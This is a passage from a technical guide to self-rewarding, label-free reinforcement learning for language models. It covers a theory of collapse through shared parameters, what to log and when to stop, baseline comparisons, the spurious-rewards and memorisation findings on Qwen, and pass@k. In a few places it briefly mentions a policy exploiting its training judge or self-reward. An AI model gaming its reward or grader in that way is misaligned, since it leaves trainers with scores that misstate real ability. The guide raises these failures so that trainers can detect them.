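The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why the number of problems matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that the parameters problems share explain this. If a shared parameter makes one answer more likely on every problem, its effect can grow faster than the policy settles on an answer to each problem separately.

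The simplest version has $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The policy samples three rollouts per problem and rewards the majority. Its preference on problem $i$ is a logit, $z_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the probability of answering +. A logit of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a logit of 0.5 means a probability of 0.62. The logit has two parts:

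$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects all the problems. The coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each one. In a language model, $v$ might stand for a preference for some format or number.

On average, the majority vote pushes a problem's logit by

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

which points toward whichever answer the policy already prefers. Including the shared part, the logit changes at the rate

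$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all problems. The first term gets smaller as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second does not, because every problem in a batch contributes to $v$.

Suppose half the problems lean toward + and half toward −, equally strongly, so their pushes on $v$ cancel. If sampling noise then moves $v$ slightly toward +, the problems leaning toward + push a little harder and the others a little less. The pushes no longer cancel, so $v$ moves further toward +.

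This happens only while the policy is fairly uncertain, with probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, a problem pushes less as the policy becomes more confident about it, which shrinks the imbalance. Collapse therefore happens when the shared bias grows large enough to give every problem the same answer before the policy settles the problems individually. Otherwise, they keep their different answers. With more problems, the policy takes longer to settle each one, so the bias has more time to grow.

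### The critical number of problems

While the problems remain uncertain, the shared bias grows by a factor of up to $e^\Lambda$, where

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N G, \qquad G = \log\frac{F^\star}{F(a)}$$

Here $a$ is the starting confidence, meaning the size of the logit before training, and $F^\star = 0.0962$ is the largest value that $F$ reaches. In Ding's simulations, about half the runs collapsed when $\Lambda$ was 2.6. The critical number of problems is therefore

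$$N_c = \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 G}$$

For a starting confidence of 0.5, $F(a)$ is 0.0576 and $G$ is 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, the critical number is $2.6/(0.01 \times 0.514)$, or about 506. Direct simulation gave 536.

The coupling of 0.1 was chosen for illustration, not measured in a language model. A coupling of 0.2 would lower the critical number to about 126, and a coupling of 0.05 would raise it to about 2,020. The similarity between 506 and the range where He and colleagues found collapse is therefore not evidence for the theory.

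The critical number also depends heavily on the policy's starting confidence. If the policy began with a logit of 1, or a probability of 0.73 for its preferred answer, the critical number would be about 4,500. If that probability began above 0.79 on every problem, the simple model would predict no collapse, however many problems there were.

Larger batches help little. Increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 problems raised the critical number only from 355 to 765. This is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' finding that unrelated errors largely cancel within a large batch. A larger batch reduces the noise that starts the shared bias, but once the bias exists, each update can strengthen it. The choice of optimiser had a larger effect. The simulated critical number was about nine times as high with the widely used Adam optimiser as with plain gradient descent.

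### Testing the theory on a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a two-layer Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained the network briefly with correct answers, then with majority votes alone.

One version used an ordinary output, and another forced the answer to reverse when the two groups of digits were swapped, which cancelled any bias toward one answer. With no shared bias, the second version never collapsed in 168 runs, including runs with 2,048 problems and a very uncertain starting model. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse in a trained network as well as in equations.

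The ordinary version also followed the predicted pattern. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, while all six did with 512 or more. Starting models that were less certain collapsed more often.

The theory was much less accurate at predicting which combinations of network and problem count would collapse. Ding's best predictor, which used measurements from before label-free training, was on the right side of 50 percent for 71 percent of the combinations. Always predicting collapse would have been right for 73 percent. The predictor did separate riskier runs from safer ones, but it underestimated the overall risk. Its average predicted probability of collapse was 46 percent, while 71 percent of runs collapsed. The theory predicted essentially no growth in the shared bias for one network, yet that network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

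One difficulty is that the coupling between problems changes during training. Some coupling is protective, because becoming more certain on one problem makes the network more certain of its existing answers to others. In one network, the measured strength of this protection fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass. But the coupling changed much less in the ordinary networks, so this change does not explain their unexpected collapses.

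Ding also tried a bonus for keeping + and − answers balanced overall. The bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer everywhere, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned an arbitrary rule that gave balanced answers. Varied answers therefore don't prove that training is healthy.

These tests did not include a pretrained language model. For now, the theory supports caution with large sets of uncertain problems, but trainers can't use it to determine how many problems are safe.

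### What to log during training

The most important tool is a labelled monitoring set, whose problems should resemble the unlabelled training problems. The reward must not use its labels in any way, including to choose votes, train a reliability network or set the reward weights. The final test needs a separate set, because the best of twenty checkpoints on the monitoring set will usually have scored well partly by luck.

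The model needs to be tested often enough to catch a short peak. In Jin and colleagues' main experiment, the token entropy reward gave its best result at step 30, so a trainer who tested only every 50 steps would have missed it. Testing every ten steps at first is reasonable, with longer gaps if little changes.

At each check, the trainer should record:

- **Accuracy on the monitoring set**, for single answers and for the majority vote, with the result for each problem.
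- **The average self-reward and how often it is right**, by scoring the monitoring problems in the same way as the training problems without updating the policy on them.
- **The share of prompts on which all rollouts agree**, since a majority vote produces no update on those prompts.
- **Entropy, answer length and repetition**, including how many answers reach the length limit.
- **The most common final answers across different problems**, because a growing share for one number may indicate a shared bias.
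- **The size of each reward's contribution**, so that a curiosity bonus or judge's score doesn't come to dominate the update unnoticed.

For majority voting, He and colleagues distinguish label accuracy (the share of problems whose majority answer is correct) from reward accuracy (the share of rollouts that get the right reward). Label accuracy is the better warning sign because the "lucky hits" seen with TTRL can keep reward accuracy high even when the labels are wrong.

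For open-ended tasks, the trainer should also regrade a fixed set of old answers and have people read a sample of new ones, because an average grade would not show changes in character like those in the persona experiment.

### When to stop

The main rule is to stop when accuracy on the monitoring set has clearly fallen below its best level. Comparing the current and best checkpoints on the same problems makes a real fall easier to recognise. Suppose the model gives one greedy answer to each of the set's 200 problems. Since the best checkpoint, 24 answers have gone from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, a net loss of 16, or 8 percentage points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the standard deviation of the net change would be $\sqrt{24+8}$, or about 5.7. The loss is nearly three times that, which is a good reason to stop.

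If 14 answers had got worse and 10 had improved, the net loss would be 4 and the standard deviation 4.9. That loss could easily be chance, so the trainer should check again before deciding. Repeated checks produce occasional false alarms, but requiring two poor results in a row avoids most of them.

A second rule applies when accuracy has stopped improving but has not yet fallen. If the self-reward rises over several checks while monitoring accuracy does not improve, the policy is probably only becoming more certain. More training may reduce variety without making the model more useful.

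A sudden change in the model's behaviour is reason to pause training, even if accuracy hasn't fallen. For example, a trainer could pause when the average answer length halves or doubles, or when more than a tenth of answers reach the length limit. No experiment has established the best thresholds, and answers can become both shorter and better when a model learns to stop rambling. The trainer should therefore read some of the answers before deciding whether to continue.

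After stopping a run, it is safer to return to the best checkpoint than to repair the last one. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, switching the reward from self-certainty to test cases worked at step 50, but switching at step 80 was too late, and the model reached only 12.5 percent. But recovery depends on the earlier reward. A model trained on token entropy until step 105 still reached 14.8 percent after the switch.

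| Sign | What to try from the best checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Self-reward rises while monitoring accuracy falls | Train on correct answers for a while, or drop the least reliable self-rewards |
| Answers become very short | Stop using sequence probability. For other confidence rewards, switch to a vote or an outside reward |
| Text repeats or reaches the length limit | Replace the entropy reward. A length limit alone does not remove the incentive |
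| One answer spreads across unrelated problems | Use fewer unlabelled problems at a time and add correct answers |
| Nearly all rollouts agree | Choose harder problems, after checking that the agreed answers are right |
| Single-answer accuracy rises but pass@k falls | Add exploration above the threshold for the chosen reward, or stop earlier |
| Judge's grades rise but people see no improvement | Replace or retrain the judge, then regrade the fixed answers |

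These are starting points, since few experiments have compared remedies after a run has begun to fail. A stronger KL penalty is not a dependable remedy. In Jin and colleagues' runs with sixteen rollouts and the token entropy reward, the penalty turned very long answers into very short ones, and final accuracy was 12.7 percent with it and 13.9 percent without it.

### Comparing the result with simpler training

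A combined method may look successful because its labels were useful, because the original prompt was poor, or because almost any training would have helped. Testing each possibility requires a different comparison.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The original model with a good prompt | Whether training was necessary |
| The same labels, without self-reward | What the self-reward added |
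| The same self-reward, without labels | What the labels added |
| The same labels, with random rewards in place of self-reward | Whether the information in the self-reward mattered |
| Correct answers for every problem, where available | How much improvement was still possible |

The most important comparison for a hybrid method is with a run trained on the same labels alone, as the TraPO results showed. Each run should get the same amount of tuning and the same method of checkpoint selection. If the hybrid uses extra labels for adjusting its weights or choosing when to stop, the labels-only run should get them too.

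The model's score before training also needs to be measured carefully. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step, since neither requires training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that putting questions in the official chat format substantially lowered the scores of two Qwen2.5 base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned it to the score it had already reached without that format.

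### Random rewards and the Qwen results

The comparison with random rewards is needed because such rewards can produce large gains, even though they contain no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found such gains in *Spurious Rewards*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500. The model scored 49.4 percent before training.

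| Reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority answer of the original model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50 percent chance of 1 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Compared with the original model, the majority-vote reward appears to work extremely well. Compared with random rewards, its advantage is only 5.7 points.

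The effect depended on the model. Rewards for wrong answers also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but random and incorrect rewards nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on the Qwen models but often produced no gain on the others. There are exceptions, including the gains Zuo and colleagues reported on Llama.

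One explanation is that training brings out a useful habit the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, its answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and its answers without code 28.0 percent. The share with code rose from 65 percent to more than 90 percent, even with random rewards. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the rise under random rewards to the clip in GRPO's update. Random advantages should cancel on average, but the clip leaves a bias toward behaviour that was already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy.

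Wu and colleagues think memorised test questions are the main cause. They gave models only the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the problems and answered only 2 percent correctly.

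They then generated new arithmetic problems and trained the same Qwen model on them. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. These results are strong evidence that the MATH-500 gains do not come from a general ability to learn from random rewards. They are weaker evidence that memorisation explains all of the gains, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by tracing how training with spurious rewards activates shortcuts inside the model.

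Both explanations can be true, since a model can have a useful coding habit and also have memorised test questions. Either way, a gain on a familiar benchmark is not enough to show that a self-reward taught the model anything. Wu and colleagues also found signs of memorisation for AMC and AIME 2024, two benchmarks common in self-reward research, but much weaker signs for AIME 2025. They tested Qwen2.5 rather than Qwen3, so their results do not show how much memorisation affects newer models.

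A trainer should therefore repeat the main comparison on at least one unrelated model family and use problems written after the models' training data ends. On AIME 2025, which was written after the training data ends for the models Shao and colleagues used, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The comparison should include random rewards even for models outside the Qwen family, to measure the effect of the training procedure without useful feedback.

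### Measuring more than one answer

Single-answer accuracy, or pass@1, does not reveal whether a model has lost the ability to find less common solutions. Pass@k does. If a model gives $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the chance that a random choice of $k$ answers contains only wrong ones. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

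Suppose a test has ten problems, and a model gives sixteen answers to each. Before training, four of the sixteen answers to each problem are correct. After training, the model always solves four problems and never solves the other six.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 96% |
| After training | 40% | 40% |

The trained model is better only for someone who takes a single answer.

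Jin and colleagues found a milder version of this loss. When they rewarded the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7 to 60.0 percent between steps 80 and 105. Reporting both measures and majority-vote accuracy makes such losses visible. Pass@k is less useful for multiple-choice questions, because enough guesses will almost always include the right option.

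### Testing other fields and open-ended answers

A reward may help only in the field used for training. Qwen3-4B did much better on one version of LiveCodeBench after training on self-certainty than after training on test cases. On AIME 2024, however, it scored 62.9 percent with self-certainty and 64.7 percent with test cases. For the smallest model Jin and colleagues tested, random rewards led to better AIME results than any of the four confidence rewards. The final tests should include the training field, a related field and some ordinary tasks the model could already do, since a model that improves at mathematics may get worse at following instructions or answering factual questions.

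Open-ended answers need a grader that was not used in training, because the policy may have learned to exploit the training judge. A judge from another model family is better, but two model judges can still share a bias, such as favoring long answers. Reporting results for answers of similar length helps detect a length bias.

Human raters remain the best check when the goal is to satisfy people. They should compare answers in varying order, without knowing which model wrote each one. The most informative comparison is with a model trained on the same human feedback but without self-reward, because beating the original model might only reflect the value of the feedback.

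Small comparisons can easily mislead. If raters prefer the new model in 30 of 50 independent comparisons, its win rate is 60 percent, but the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no difference. With 400 comparisons and the same win rate, the margin is about 5 points.
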